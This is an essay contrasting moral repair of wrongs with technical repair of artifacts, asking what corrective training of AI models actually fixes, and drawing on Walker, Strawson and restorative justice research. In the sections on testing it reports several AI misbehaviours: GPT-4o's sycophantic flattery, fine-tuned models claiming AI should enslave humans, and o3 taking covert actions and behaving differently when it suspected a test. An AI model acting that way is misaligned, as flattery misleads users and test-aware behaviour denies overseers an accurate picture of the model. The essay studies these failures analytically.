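# Moral repair after wrongdoing and the repair of a malfunctioning artifact: what corrective training of an AI model repairs

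## Two meanings of repair

Moral repair, a term from the philosopher Margaret Urban Walker, is the work of restoring trust and standing after one person has wronged another. Someone has standing if others owe them decent conduct and they may call others to account. Repairing an artifact, a thing made for a use, means getting it to serve that use again after a malfunction. English uses "repair" for both, and this rarely causes confusion. With artificial intelligence (AI) models, it can. When a model's output hurts someone, the developer can train the model further and announce that the problem is fixed, which could mean either kind of repair.

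### The case of Ana

In an invented case, Ana picks up a new medicine and asks her pharmacy's AI assistant how much to take. It answers with twice the correct dose. She takes that dose, falls ill and spends two nights in hospital, where a doctor works out that the dose was wrong. The hospital tells the pharmacy, and the pharmacy reports the error to the developer, a separate company that built the model behind the assistant. The developer retrains the model, and a month later the assistant answers the same question correctly. By then Ana is well, but she has heard nothing from either company.

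What the developer has repaired depends first on what retraining does. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The estimates depend on a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. The developer set these numbers by training, which means running the model on large amounts of text and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then deployed the model, or put it to work for other people, in a pharmacy's app. Something in the weights made the model output a double dose, but there is usually no single entry that an engineer could look up and correct like a misprint in a leaflet.

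Corrective training is further training after an incident. It changes the model's weights again, making some outputs less likely and others more likely. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that the model used to give the double dose to one in every fifty people who asked about the medicine, and now gives it to one in five thousand. The next customer with Ana's prescription has good reason to welcome this hundredfold improvement, but it only affects what the model will probably output from now on and cannot undo Ana's own dose.

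### Harm, wrong and the people involved

Ana suffered a harm, a setback to her interests that included illness, a hospital stay and perhaps some lost wages. She may also have suffered a wrong, a breach of what somebody owed her. Either can occur without the other. If the assistant had given the correct dose and Ana had reacted to it because of an allergy that nobody could have known about, she would have been just as ill, but nobody would have wronged her. Suppose instead that the developer released the model without checking its doses at all, and that another customer, Ben, got the same bad reply but followed the label on the box. Ben would be unharmed, but he could still complain, with some justice, that the company had risked his health.

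The philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) illustrates the gap in *Freedom and Resentment*. If someone treads on his hand by accident while trying to help him, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt or a wish to injure him, but he would feel a resentment in the second case that he would not feel in the first. People mind what an action reveals about the other person's attitude to them. Strawson lists indifference alongside contempt and malevolence. This matters for Ana because presumably nobody at either company wished her ill, and any complaint she has will be that they took too little care.

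Whether she has such a complaint depends on facts she lacks. Perhaps the developer carefully tested thousands of doses and missed this one. "They didn't know" is the first kind of excuse Strawson discusses. The party that offers it remains fully responsible in general, but asks the injured person to see that this particular injury was compatible with proper regard for her. Excuses like this are offered and accepted within a relationship, and so are requests for forgiveness. On Strawson's account, someone who asks for forgiveness acknowledges that the attitude behind the act was open to resentment, and repudiates that attitude for the future. Retraining somewhat resembles the repudiation, since it also concerns the future, but it includes nothing that corresponds to the acknowledgment, and nobody has offered Ana an excuse either.

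Ana is a user of the assistant, because she typed the question, and also an affected party, meaning someone the incident harmed or wronged. The user and the affected party are often different people. If Ana had asked on behalf of her father, he would have been the one in hospital, possibly without knowing that the app existed. A company that searched only its account holders for people it owed an explanation would miss him. Most users are not affected parties. They never asked about that medicine, so they have nothing to forgive, though they gain from the retraining.

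Strawson's essay is best known for contrasting two attitudes toward people. In the participant attitude, one deals with another person as a party to a relationship, whom one can resent, thank or forgive. In the objective attitude, one sees the person as a subject for treatment, as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson is writing about human beings, in particular small children and people whose psychological condition makes ordinary demands inappropriate, though he thinks anybody can view a normal adult this way for a while, as a refuge from the strains of involvement or as an aid to policy. The two attitudes can coexist to a degree, but they are strongly opposed. Someone who takes a wholly objective view of a man can fight him and even negotiate with him, but cannot quarrel or reason with him. Strawson's list includes training, so corrective training falls under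 the objective attitude almost by name. That is no criticism when the thing being trained is an artifact, because nobody owes an artifact the participant attitude. The contrast matters more in Ana's case. If a company logs her illness as a data point, removes the cause and closes the file, it has taken the objective attitude toward her as well as toward the model.

### One idea of repair, or several

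The philosopher Elizabeth Spelman thinks that the different uses of the word "repair" refer to a shared activity. Her book *Repair: The Impulse to Restore in a Fragile World* (2002) presents human beings as *Homo reparans*, the repairing animal. Lowinger, in *Literature Review*, describes its range as running from household chores and car maintenance to surgery, reparations and restorative justice, the approach to wrongdoing that focuses on who was harmed, what they need and who is obliged to meet that need. In a passage quoted by Harvey in *Spelman cups*, Spelman writes that repairers "share the aim of maintaining some kind of continuity with the past" when something has broken it. By contrast, a destroyer wants to be rid of what is there, a creator starts afresh, and a replacer has decided that the original is not worth mending.

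The developer in Ana's case could have acted as a replacer. Instead of retraining the old model, the company could have withdrawn it and put a newer one behind the same app. In Spelman's terms, that would not have repaired the model, yet Ana's question would get the right answer, and her own situation would be the same as it is now. The company owes her the same thing whether it mended its product or swapped it. A relationship can also end in replacement, as it would if Ana found another pharmacy.

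Kirkus Reviews' review of *Repair* describes the different aims Spelman finds among people who mend objects. A car mechanic wants an engine that runs and doors that open and close. A restorer of vintage motorcycles wants authentic parts from the same make and model, so that the machine looks as it did when it left the factory. Conservators of paintings practise an "invisible mending" that must be reversible, well documented, and approved by both curator and artist. A developer who retrains a model is most like the mechanic, because it has no attachment to the original model and cares only whether the model now works. The conservators' work shows that repairing an object can include duties to people, since they must keep a record that others can check and get someone else's consent, though nobody asked Ana to do either.

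Kirkus Reviews criticized Spelman's breadth, finding that she drops each example almost as soon as she raises it and that her thesis of a universal urge to repair keeps her from looking properly at culture or class. Spelman does accept that some things cannot be mended. Taylor (2003), in *Repair zone*, highlights her chapter on the irreparable, which discusses the memories of Holocaust survivors and interviewers who are too eager to find healing in them. On Taylor's reading of the chapter, talk of repair can extend the damage it hides.

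The French philosopher Johann Michel later tried to develop a single concept of repair by analogy, in a 2021 book that Bessone reviews in *Homo reparans*. He argues that compensation is to law, and apologies are to society, what healing is to the living body. In each domain, people recognize an equilibrium, something disrupts it, and they deliberately try to restore it. Bessone admires the method but doubts that the earlier equilibrium was always real, or real for everyone. She also points out that an analogy between domains is badly suited to showing what happens where they meet, as they do in Ana's case. Even if retraining is to the model what an apology is to a relationship, we can't conclude from the analogy that retraining does anything for the relationship.

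Reeves-Evison and Rainey (2018) say more directly, in *Ethico-Aesthetic Repairs*, that repairing one thing can affect whatever it is connected to, but does not automatically do so. Mending a public monument may partly mend the community around it, or it may do the opposite. Another of their examples is a software update that patches a fault in a program but leaves a customer's hardware unusable. In *Repair*, a survey of the anthropological literature, Drotbohm (2026) adds that social and political repair, unlike mechanical repair, is "rarely complete or unambiguous". Her example is South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which heard public testimony about the crimes of apartheid. Many survivors felt that it had acknowledged their harm without healing it. Ana's situation is roughly the reverse, because somebody has acted on the cause of her harm but nobody has acknowledged the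 harm to her.

### What is repaired, and by what standard

Encarnacion's *Two Standards of Repair*, which draws on the law of damages, separates two questions that people often confuse: what is being repaired, and what standard decides whether the repair has succeeded. A repair might be of a body, a piece of property or a relationship, and he counts Walker's moral repair, which aims at trust and hope in shared values and responsibility, as a repair of relationships. He then contrasts two standards. Restorative repair aims to undo the damage as though it had never happened. His model for it is a motorcycle owner in Spelman's book who turns down safety improvements because they would spoil the factory style, and courts appeal to the same ideal when they say that damages make a plaintiff "whole". In resilient repair, the repairer accepts that the break happened and works with what is left. His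 model for this is *kintsugi*, the Japanese craft of joining broken pottery with an adhesive that contains gold dust, so that the cracks stay visible and the bowl is in some respect better than before.

"Better than before" is a demanding standard, and plenty of genuine repair falls short of both ideals. The Lagos radio technicians in Drotbohm's survey work with makeshift parts, often without manuals, and get radios working well enough to play for now. Encarnacion acknowledges that for some people, simply carrying on after a terrible event may be a remarkable achievement, whether or not it counts as betterment.

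Corrective training fits neither of Encarnacion's ideals neatly. There may be no earlier state to restore, since the model may never have given the right dose reliably. If all goes well, retraining makes the model better than it was, which resembles the resilient ideal, but it leaves no gold seam, because a customer who reads the new answer cannot tell that there was ever an old one. Some of Encarnacion's reasons for preferring resilient repair are practical, as when people rebuild on higher ground after a flood. Others are expressive and concern what rebuilding conveys to other people. After the 1995 bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, the authorities put up a new building that was less vulnerable to bombs and turned the old site into a memorial. A silent retraining resembles the new building. It can fully satisfy the practical reasons but not the expressive ones, because a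 repair cannot convey anything to people who don't know about it.

Mending a bowl also differs from mending matters with a person in who decides what counts as better. The owner of a bowl can decide this alone, as can the developer of a model, but Encarnacion argues that people must have a central part in deciding what "better" means in their own case. He also denies that repairing harm and repairing relationships compete, citing Walker's view that wrongdoers must repair the harm before they can repair the relationship. Retraining does not complete even that first step with Ana, because it makes future harm less likely without repairing the harm done to her.

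None of this settles the matter against the developer. Ana might be relieved to learn of the retraining, and an apology might not be worth much without it. But suppose a developer retrains a model after an incident, makes the bad output as rare as anyone could reasonably ask, and does nothing else. Has the developer repaired anything between itself and the people the incident harmed or wronged, or only its product?

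## How an artifact is repaired, and how a model is

A developer that has repaired only its product has still made a repair, and philosophers of technology and engineers have described in some detail what that involves. Most of them were thinking of drills, coffee makers or flight computers. A language model differs from all of these, and some of the differences affect how to tell whether a repair has worked.

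### What counts as a malfunction

An artifact malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. The hard part is saying what it is supposed to do. A car dependably carries people, makes noise and pollutes the air, but only carrying people is its function. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, explain the difference with use plans. A use plan is a series of considered actions, some involving objects, by which someone tries to reach a goal. The use plan for a coffee maker includes pouring in water and filling the filter with ground coffee. On their account, designing consists mainly of working out such a plan and communicating it to users. Noise is not a function of a car because the designers' plan for carrying people does not rely on it.

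Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Malfunctioning*, call a use of an artifact proper if it follows a plan with social backing, typically because recognized designers drew it up. They call a use effective if the plan is a rational way to reach the goal. The two usually coincide, but designers make mistakes, and then someone can follow a coffee maker's instructions exactly and get no coffee. Malfunctioning is, roughly, this gap between proper and effective use, though Houkes and Vermaas concede that a full description would be more intricate.

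Franssen concludes in *The normativity of artefacts* that when people call a drill good, poor or broken, they are talking about reasons for action. To call something a malfunctioning drill is to say that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling. The reason applies only to the use in question, so a burnt-out iron can still make a fine paperweight. The reason may not be decisive either, because a bank robber with a jammed gun might still get the money by waving it. People can also have reasons not to use a thing that works. A twelve-year-old shouldn't drive a working car to school, and a clinical thermometer isn't broken just because it can't measure an oven's temperature.

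On this account, "the drill ought to work" is a remark about what people have reason to do, since the drill itself has no obligations. If it breaks, its owner has a reason to stop using it and may have a complaint against whoever made or sold it. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, similarly thinks that an explanation of how an artifact works can leave the norms to a theory of its function. An engineer could trace every calculation behind a model's output and still not know from the calculations alone whether the output was a malfunction.

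These accounts work best for things with one clear use. Houkes and Vermaas acknowledge that a cell phone has a role in many use plans, or in none clearly. Chatbots are a more extreme case. Someone may use the same chatbot to fix a spreadsheet and to talk through a divorce, though its developer planned mainly for spreadsheets. Franssen, in *The Goodness and Kindhood of Artefacts*, points out that a rock can be good for cracking a nut without being a nutcracker, because nobody designed it for nuts. If the chatbot gives poor advice about the divorce, the developer might likewise say that it wasn't designed for that use. That reply is weak if the developer knew that many people used the chatbot this way and let them continue.

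### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the standard vocabulary for what goes wrong in a computing system. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

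*Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error* (Ananny, 2022) describes a case that fits these terms well. British air accident investigators found in 2021 that the airline TUI had been miscalculating the weight of its flights. Its software counted every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child weighing about 77 pounds, but many were adults and should have been counted at about 152 pounds. The fault was the rule about "Miss", which was dormant when the passenger was a girl and became active when a woman used the title. The error was the wrong weight in the program's records, and the failure occurred when the program gave the crew a wrong total. TUI changed the software to use the passenger's age instead.

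Avižienis and colleagues divide fault removal into steps. Engineers check whether the system has the properties it should. If it does not, they diagnose the fault and correct it, then repeat the check, since removing one fault can introduce another. If the system is already in use, they often isolate the fault first with a temporary patch and remove it properly later.

The repair has succeeded when the artifact serves its use again, someone has tested that it does, and the work has broken nothing else. The repairer doesn't have to address anyone, and a mechanic can mend a car while its owner is asleep. Avižienis and colleagues define a "user" as anything that receives a service, including another machine. They bring in human judgment when a bad decision has led to injury or death, because a board of inquiry or a court may then have to decide whether there was professional malpractice. But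 that is an investigation of the people who built the system, and engineers can finish the repair without it.

### The steps of corrective training

Developers follow a broadly similar sequence when they retrain a model, though each step is less certain than it was for TUI.

First they try to reproduce the failure by giving the model the original prompt and variations on it. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce a bad output one time and a good one the next. If the failure occurs once in fifty attempts, as it did in Ana's pharmacy app, they need about 150 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Ordinary software also has faults that engineers can't reliably trigger. Avižienis and colleagues call these faults "elusive" and think they make up most of the faults left in large programs.

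The developer then looks for a likely cause, such as bad examples in the training data, a recent change to the training method, or something in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's conversation). The diagnosis usually remains a hypothesis.

Next, staff prepare material for the new training. They can write examples, each pairing a prompt with a good response, or build a grader, which is a program or another model that scores responses. Examples suit fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the weights to make the example responses more likely. A grader suits reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes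 how the company uses both methods, in that order, to update the models in its chatbot ChatGPT. The scores in the second stage come from several sources, called reward signals, which cover qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much each signal counts, and this affects how the finished model behaves.

TUI could change its rule about "Miss" and leave the rest of the program alone, but corrective training can also alter outputs that nobody considered when preparing the examples. The developer should therefore test for the original failure, using prompts that were not in the training material, and then test for side effects. If both tests go well, it can release the model in stages, first to a small share of users, while keeping the old version ready to restore.

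### The GPT-4o rollback

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. OpenAI's own training had made the updated model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

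OpenAI's account of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI ran its standard sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which some users got the new model and others the old one, and those with the new one seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. It released the model, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

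OpenAI ended the incident with a patch and a return to an old version, so we learn little from these measures about how well corrective training works. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, the company promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts later to steer the model away from sycophancy. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same order, with a temporary fix first and the correction afterwards. The case does show how a model can pass every formal test and still fail in use, because a developer can only test for failures it has thought to measure.

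### How much a clean test result shows

Even if the developer has the right test and the retrained model passes it every time, the model's failure rate could still be above zero. The developer can use simple statistics to calculate how high it could be.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model fails on any one test, and suppose that the tests are independent of each other. The chance of passing all $n$ tests is then $(1-p)^n$. To find a 95% upper bound on $p$, we look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

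$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is approximately $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, or one failure in a thousand uses. At 10 million uses a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't rule out 10,000. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

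A model that still malfunctions can also pass every test. If it fails once in every 5,000 uses, a developer that runs 3,000 tests has about a 55% chance of seeing no failures. Whether that failure rate is acceptable depends on what the failures do. Avižienis and colleagues call a system dependable if it avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so a rate that is acceptable for dull jokes could be intolerable for double doses of medicine.

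The calculation is less discouraging if the developer tests the kind of prompt that used to cause trouble. Suppose the old model failed on 2% of these prompts and the retrained model passes all 3,000 tests of the same kind. The upper bound on the failure rate is again 0.1%, so the rate has probably fallen at least twentyfold. That is good evidence of improvement, but only for prompts of that kind.

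The rule of three also depends on tests that are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question may amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because a model that gets one wording right will probably get most of the others right. Avižienis and colleagues use "coverage" for how well the situations in an analysis represent those the system will meet in use. They think checking this precisely takes more knowledge of the technology and its intended use than anyone can generally achieve. Their example systems include cash dispensers and satellites. The problem is presumably worse for a chatbot, because people can type anything into it.

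### Side effects and recognized tests

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in seemingly unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the responses contained security holes and did not mention them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

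This experiment shows that the subject matter of training examples is a poor guide to how far their effects will spread. It doesn't show that ordinary fixes have such dramatic results, because a developer doing corrective training would use good examples rather than bad ones. Sometimes the spread helps with repair. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to correct models that had gone wrong in this way. The GPT-4o update is a milder case of unwanted side effects, from a real product. OpenAI was trying to make better use of user feedback and ended up with a model that encouraged users' anger. A developer therefore has to look for side effects well beyond the topic of the original incident, and the rule of three applies separately to everything it checks.

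Tests can also mislead if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's model o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the reasoning the model wrote before acting often included remarks that the situation was probably a test, and the researchers found evidence that such remarks affected its behavior. Covert actions were rarer when the reasoning treated the situation as a test than when it did not. The researchers could not rule out that this accounted for part of the improvement.

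More tests of the same kind would not solve this. Thirty million clean results would show that the model very rarely fails in tests, but they would reveal little about real use if the model responds differently there. Developers can make their tests more realistic or monitor the model after release. OpenAI discovered the sycophancy through monitoring, but by then the update had reached ChatGPT's users.

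### Where the fault lies

A broken toaster differs from others of the same design, so its owner can tell that the toaster is broken and the design is sound. There was no such contrast with GPT-4o, because the update was sycophantic with users in general. In one sense the update worked, since OpenAI had trained it partly to earn users' approval, and it did. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode describes sycophantic models in general as exploiting the quirks of human evaluators instead of producing better responses. If a model is supposed to do whatever its training rewarded, GPT-4o did not malfunction, and the fault was in the design of the training.

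That standard is too generous, since by it a model could hardly ever malfunction unless training had failed to take hold. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published guidelines for model behavior, discouraged sycophancy, so the update failed by the company's own standard. Avižienis and colleagues would count the incident as a failure even without the guidelines, because they define failure by what the system is for and allow that the written specification may describe this badly. They also have a category for faults that come from bad decisions made without meaning harm. These faults often result from trade-offs, and the people responsible may recognize them only after the system has behaved unacceptably. OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts seems to belong in this category.

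It matters whether one blames the model or the design. A toaster repairer can replace the broken part and leave the factory alone. But if a model's training process was at fault, a developer that corrects that model and keeps the same reward signals may well produce the same failure in the next one. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its review process and would block future releases over behavior problems even if the A/B tests looked good.

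Ananny argues that people decide what counts as an algorithmic error when they choose how much of the surrounding system to look at, so calling something an algorithmic error already takes a view of what has broken. His main example comes from a task force at his own university, which examined software that watched students through their webcams during exams and flagged possible cheating. The software was worse at detecting the faces of dark-skinned students. The vendor called this a technical problem, promised an update that the university could not independently verify, and suggested that students of color shine a light on their faces.

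The task force saw other places where the error might lie. The software was designed for use in a quiet room, which poorer students might not have. Teachers might trust its flags too readily. The university also relied on large classes, which made automated surveillance attractive. The task force found no evidence that the software had actually harmed anyone, and the university stopped using it on the grounds that it was unreliable. Ananny thinks the decision was right but narrow, because the university kept its large classes and its plagiarism detectors.

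One can describe the GPT-4o incident narrowly or broadly in the same way. The software blogger Willison (2025) praised OpenAI's longer account, comparing it to a good report on a service outage, but for "an AI personality bug". A bug is in the product, where a developer can fix it. OpenAI's account is broader, and also covers the missing tests, the decision to release, and the company's failure to announce the update properly. OpenAI also acknowledged that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. But it did not discuss whether anyone had acted on the model's advice during those few days, or what it might owe them if they had.

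## What moral repair requires

If someone quit a job because GPT-4o had encouraged the idea, OpenAI could bring back the older model and still not know what, if anything, it owed that person. Answering that question requires an account of what people owe one another after a wrong, and Walker (2006) gives an unusually full one in *Moral Repair*. Walker describes the feelings and expectations that ordinarily keep people answerable to one another, then uses them to work out what a wrong damages and what would repair it.

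### Expectations, trust and hope

People expect things in two senses. A commuter who expects the train to be late is making a prediction. A woman who expects her brother to repay a loan may be predicting too, but mainly she thinks that he ought to repay it and that she is entitled to complain if he doesn't. Walker calls this a normative expectation. Someone can hold one while seriously doubting that it will be met, as Laitinen points out in a review of *Moral Repair*, so the woman can go on expecting repayment from a brother who has never repaid anyone.

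Trust, in Walker's sense, includes an expectation of this kind. Someone who "trusts" a bridge only predicts that it will hold, but someone who trusts her brother also holds him responsible for doing what she relies on him to do. People extend a thinner version of this trust to strangers. Passengers fall asleep on a bus because they assume, usually without noticing, that nobody will rob them. Walker calls this default trust, and a serious wrong can damage it along with the trust between the two people involved. A passenger who is robbed may stop sleeping on buses and start to doubt his own judgment of people.

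Walker thinks hope is even more basic. To hope for something, a person must want it and believe it possible, even if only barely, while the outcome is still open or unknown to her. The hope must also affect what she imagines, feels or does. Walker (2017) explains in *Hope(s) after Genocide* why trust depends on hope. After a grave wrong, victims can find out whether other people are trustworthy only by risking renewed contact with them, and they will take that risk only if they think it could turn out well. She quotes survivors of the Rwandan genocide, one of whom told an interviewer, "I expect betrayal." Someone who expects betrayal has little reason to risk contact that might prove her wrong.

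### Resentment, forgiveness and amends

People usually respond with resentment when someone violates a normative expectation. The philosopher Jean Hampton explained resentment as a defense of one's self-esteem against the suggestion that one deserves no better. According to another review of *Moral Repair* (Wilburn 2007), Walker finds this too narrow because she thinks people resent threats to norms they assume everyone shares. A man can resent a stranger for dropping litter in a park, even though the stranger has never noticed him and has not belittled him.

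People who voice resentment want an answer. Walker words this answer as "be assured, trust again" or "be assured, we judge as you do". The offender or other people can give it by confirming that the offender broke a norm and that the norm protects the person complaining. Walker also distinguishes whether resentment is justified from whether to take it seriously. If many members of a community feel resentment, this may show that they are losing their attachment to the community, even when their particular complaints are weak.

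The victim may offer forgiveness. Philosophers have defined it as giving up resentment, restoring the relationship, or settling a wrong in the past so that it no longer governs the future. Walker thinks all of these are common but none is necessary to forgiveness. A widow might forgive the drunk driver who killed her husband even though she is still angry and the driver has died too, which leaves no relationship to restore.

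She is stricter about amends, which have to come from someone responsible for the wrong. In the book's last chapter, *Making Amends* (2006), Walker defines them as acts that someone who acknowledges responsibility for a wrong performs to redress it. Suppose a staircase collapses under a tenant, and the landlord pays her hospital bill "as a gesture of goodwill" while denying that he neglected the stairs. The payment may be compassionate, and may even be his duty, but by Walker's definition he has not made amends. According to a later statement of hers, quoted in *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026), his acknowledgment would require him to accept that the wrong happened, appreciate the insult to the tenant as well as the harm, and affirm that she deserves repair as a matter of justice. Calling the payment goodwill denies this last point, because it treats the payment as a gift to which she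 has no claim.

The obligation to make amends doesn't lapse just because the situation changes. Laitinen contrasts it with the reason to open an umbrella, which disappears when the rain stops, whereas a wrongdoer still has reason to make amends long after the act. On Franssen's account, the reason not to use a broken drill also disappears once somebody mends it, but the tenant still has a claim on the landlord after the stairs are rebuilt.

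### The six tasks

Walker defines moral repair as "restoring or creating trust and hope in a shared sense of value and responsibility". She divides it into six tasks, which Wong and Rieder (2025) summarize in *After Harm*, a paper that applies her account to algorithms. In an invented case that can illustrate all six, the treasurer of a youth football club takes the money that parents had saved for a tournament abroad, and the children can't go.

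1. Placing responsibility on the wrongdoer and on others who share it. The club establishes that the treasurer took the money and that the committee had not looked at the accounts for three years.
2. Acknowledging and addressing the wrong and the harm. The treasurer tells the families what he did and pays the money back, and the committee admits its own negligence.
3. Reinstating moral standards where the wrong has made people doubt their authority. Some members had begun to joke that every treasurer helps himself. The committee tells them that this was theft, and from then on it requires two signatures for each withdrawal.
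4. Creating or replenishing people's trust that others share these standards and will respond to them. The new treasurer shows the parents the accounts every month and answers their questions, and they start paying into the fund again.
5. Awakening or feeding the hope that the standards, and the people who hold them, deserve trust. A family that was about to leave stays for one more season to see whether the club improves.
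6. Reconnecting the wrongdoer and the people he wronged, as far as possible, in a morally adequate relationship. Two years later the old treasurer marks out the pitch on Saturdays and the parents talk to him, though nobody offers him the accounts.

The treasurer can't do most of this alone. He can confess and repay, but the parents decide whether to stay in the club and whether to have him back. If he had fled abroad, the club could still have told the families that he had taken the money, admitted its negligence and changed its rules, but it could not have confessed for him.

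### Why Walker starts from the victim

Walker opens *Moral Repair* with *Death and the Maiden*, a play by Chilean Ariel Dorfman. Its main character, Paulina Salas, survived rape and torture under a military government. One night her husband brings home a stranger who helped him on the road, and Paulina recognizes the voice of the doctor who presided over her torture. She knocks the man out, ties him to a chair and threatens to kill him.

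Walker thinks the play follows the formula of a revenge story too well, but she draws attention to other details. When Paulina first hears a car approaching, she runs for a gun because she is terrified. She has also realized that the truth commission her husband will lead covers only cases that ended in death, so it will never hear hers. Once the doctor is tied up, she first makes him listen to her story. She imagines having him raped, but decides she really wants a full confession in his own handwriting. Near the end she asks only that he repent. Walker concludes that Paulina needs "validation, voice, and vindication", and asks whether she would have turned to violence if she'd had any other way to get them.

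A play can't establish what victims want, and Walker says there is no one thing they all want. She cites Alicia Partnoy, a poet who survived secret detention in Argentina and who objected that Dorfman had turned the victim into a madwoman. But the limited mandate of the play's commission was based on that of Chile's first truth commission, which documented only victims who had been killed or were presumed dead. A new investigation in 2004 finally drew on the testimony of 35,000 people who had survived torture.

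Philosophers had written a great deal about guilt, blame and punishment before Walker's book, but much less about apology and reparation. If the only question is what to do with the wrongdoer, a court can close a case without anyone having spoken to the victim. Walker wanted to correct this focus on the wrongdoer, though she thinks punishment can sometimes be part of the repair.

Walker's emphasis on victims also explains why she gives communities some responsibility for repair. Wrongdoers are often least willing to accept responsibility in the gravest cases, and if repair depended on them alone, a torturer could deny his victim any repair by keeping quiet. Communities also have their own responsibilities, because they maintain the norms and institutions that were supposed to protect the victim and may have failed to use them. Walker uses the term "normative abandonment" for cases where a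 community ignores a victim, doubts her word or takes the wrongdoer's side, and she describes it as a second injury.

A community can do only part of the repair in the wrongdoer's place. It can believe the victim, put the facts on record and enforce the norm. But if it had no part in the wrong, it can't make amends, because amends, as Walker defines them, must come from someone who accepts responsibility for the wrong. Until the wrongdoer accepts that responsibility, part of the repair remains undone.

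### Restorative justice and the conferencing trials

Walker's account has much in common with restorative justice. The movement's questions about harms, needs and obligations come from Howard Zehr, an American criminologist who helped found it. He contrasts them with the questions a criminal court asks about which law was broken, who broke it and what punishment they deserve. A court could convict the football club's treasurer without learning that the children had missed their tournament.

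John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, pays more attention to the offender. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), he distinguishes two ways of shaming someone. People can treat an offender as permanently bad, which Braithwaite expects to drive him toward others who approve of crime. Or they can condemn what he did while continuing to respect him, and afterwards readmit him to the community.

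In *Making Amends* (2009), Linda Radzik understands atonement as reconciliation. A wrongdoer atones by becoming someone with whom others could reasonably resume a moral relationship. This usually requires him to improve morally, communicate respectfully with the victim and repair the harm. Vives-Gabriel, Van Lent and Wettstein (2023) cite Radzik in arguing that companies must recognize the moral authority that victims have over them. A wrongdoer who decides alone what amends he owes and when he has made them has not recognized this authority.

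Some of these ideas can be tested, at least indirectly. In *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomized trials of restorative justice conferences for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programs. In a conference, a trained facilitator brings together the offender, the victim and their families or friends. The offender describes the crime, the victim and the others describe the harm, and then everyone discusses how the offender might repair it. The facilitator writes down what they agree on, and the offender signs it.

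The reviewers found ten suitable trials on three continents, with 1,879 offenders and 734 interviewed victims. The crimes included burglary, robbery and serious assault. In each trial, the offender and the victim first agreed to meet, and a random draw then decided whether their case would go to a conference. Some conferences replaced prosecution, and others were held in addition to it. The reviewers compared the groups as the draw had assigned them, even when a planned conference never took place, so their estimate is probably smaller than the effect of the conferences that did happen.

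Over the next two years, offenders in the conference groups had fewer new convictions (or arrests, in one trial). The group averages differed by 0.155 standard deviations, a modest effect. The difference was in this direction in nine of the ten trials. In the seven British trials, the savings from prevented crime were about eight times the cost of the conferences.

The effect on victims was larger. They were more satisfied with how their cases were handled, by 0.327 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average victim in the conference group was more satisfied than about 63% of those in the comparison group. Strang and colleagues also found that victims in the conference groups were more likely to receive an apology and to rate it as sincere. They were less inclined to seek revenge and had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

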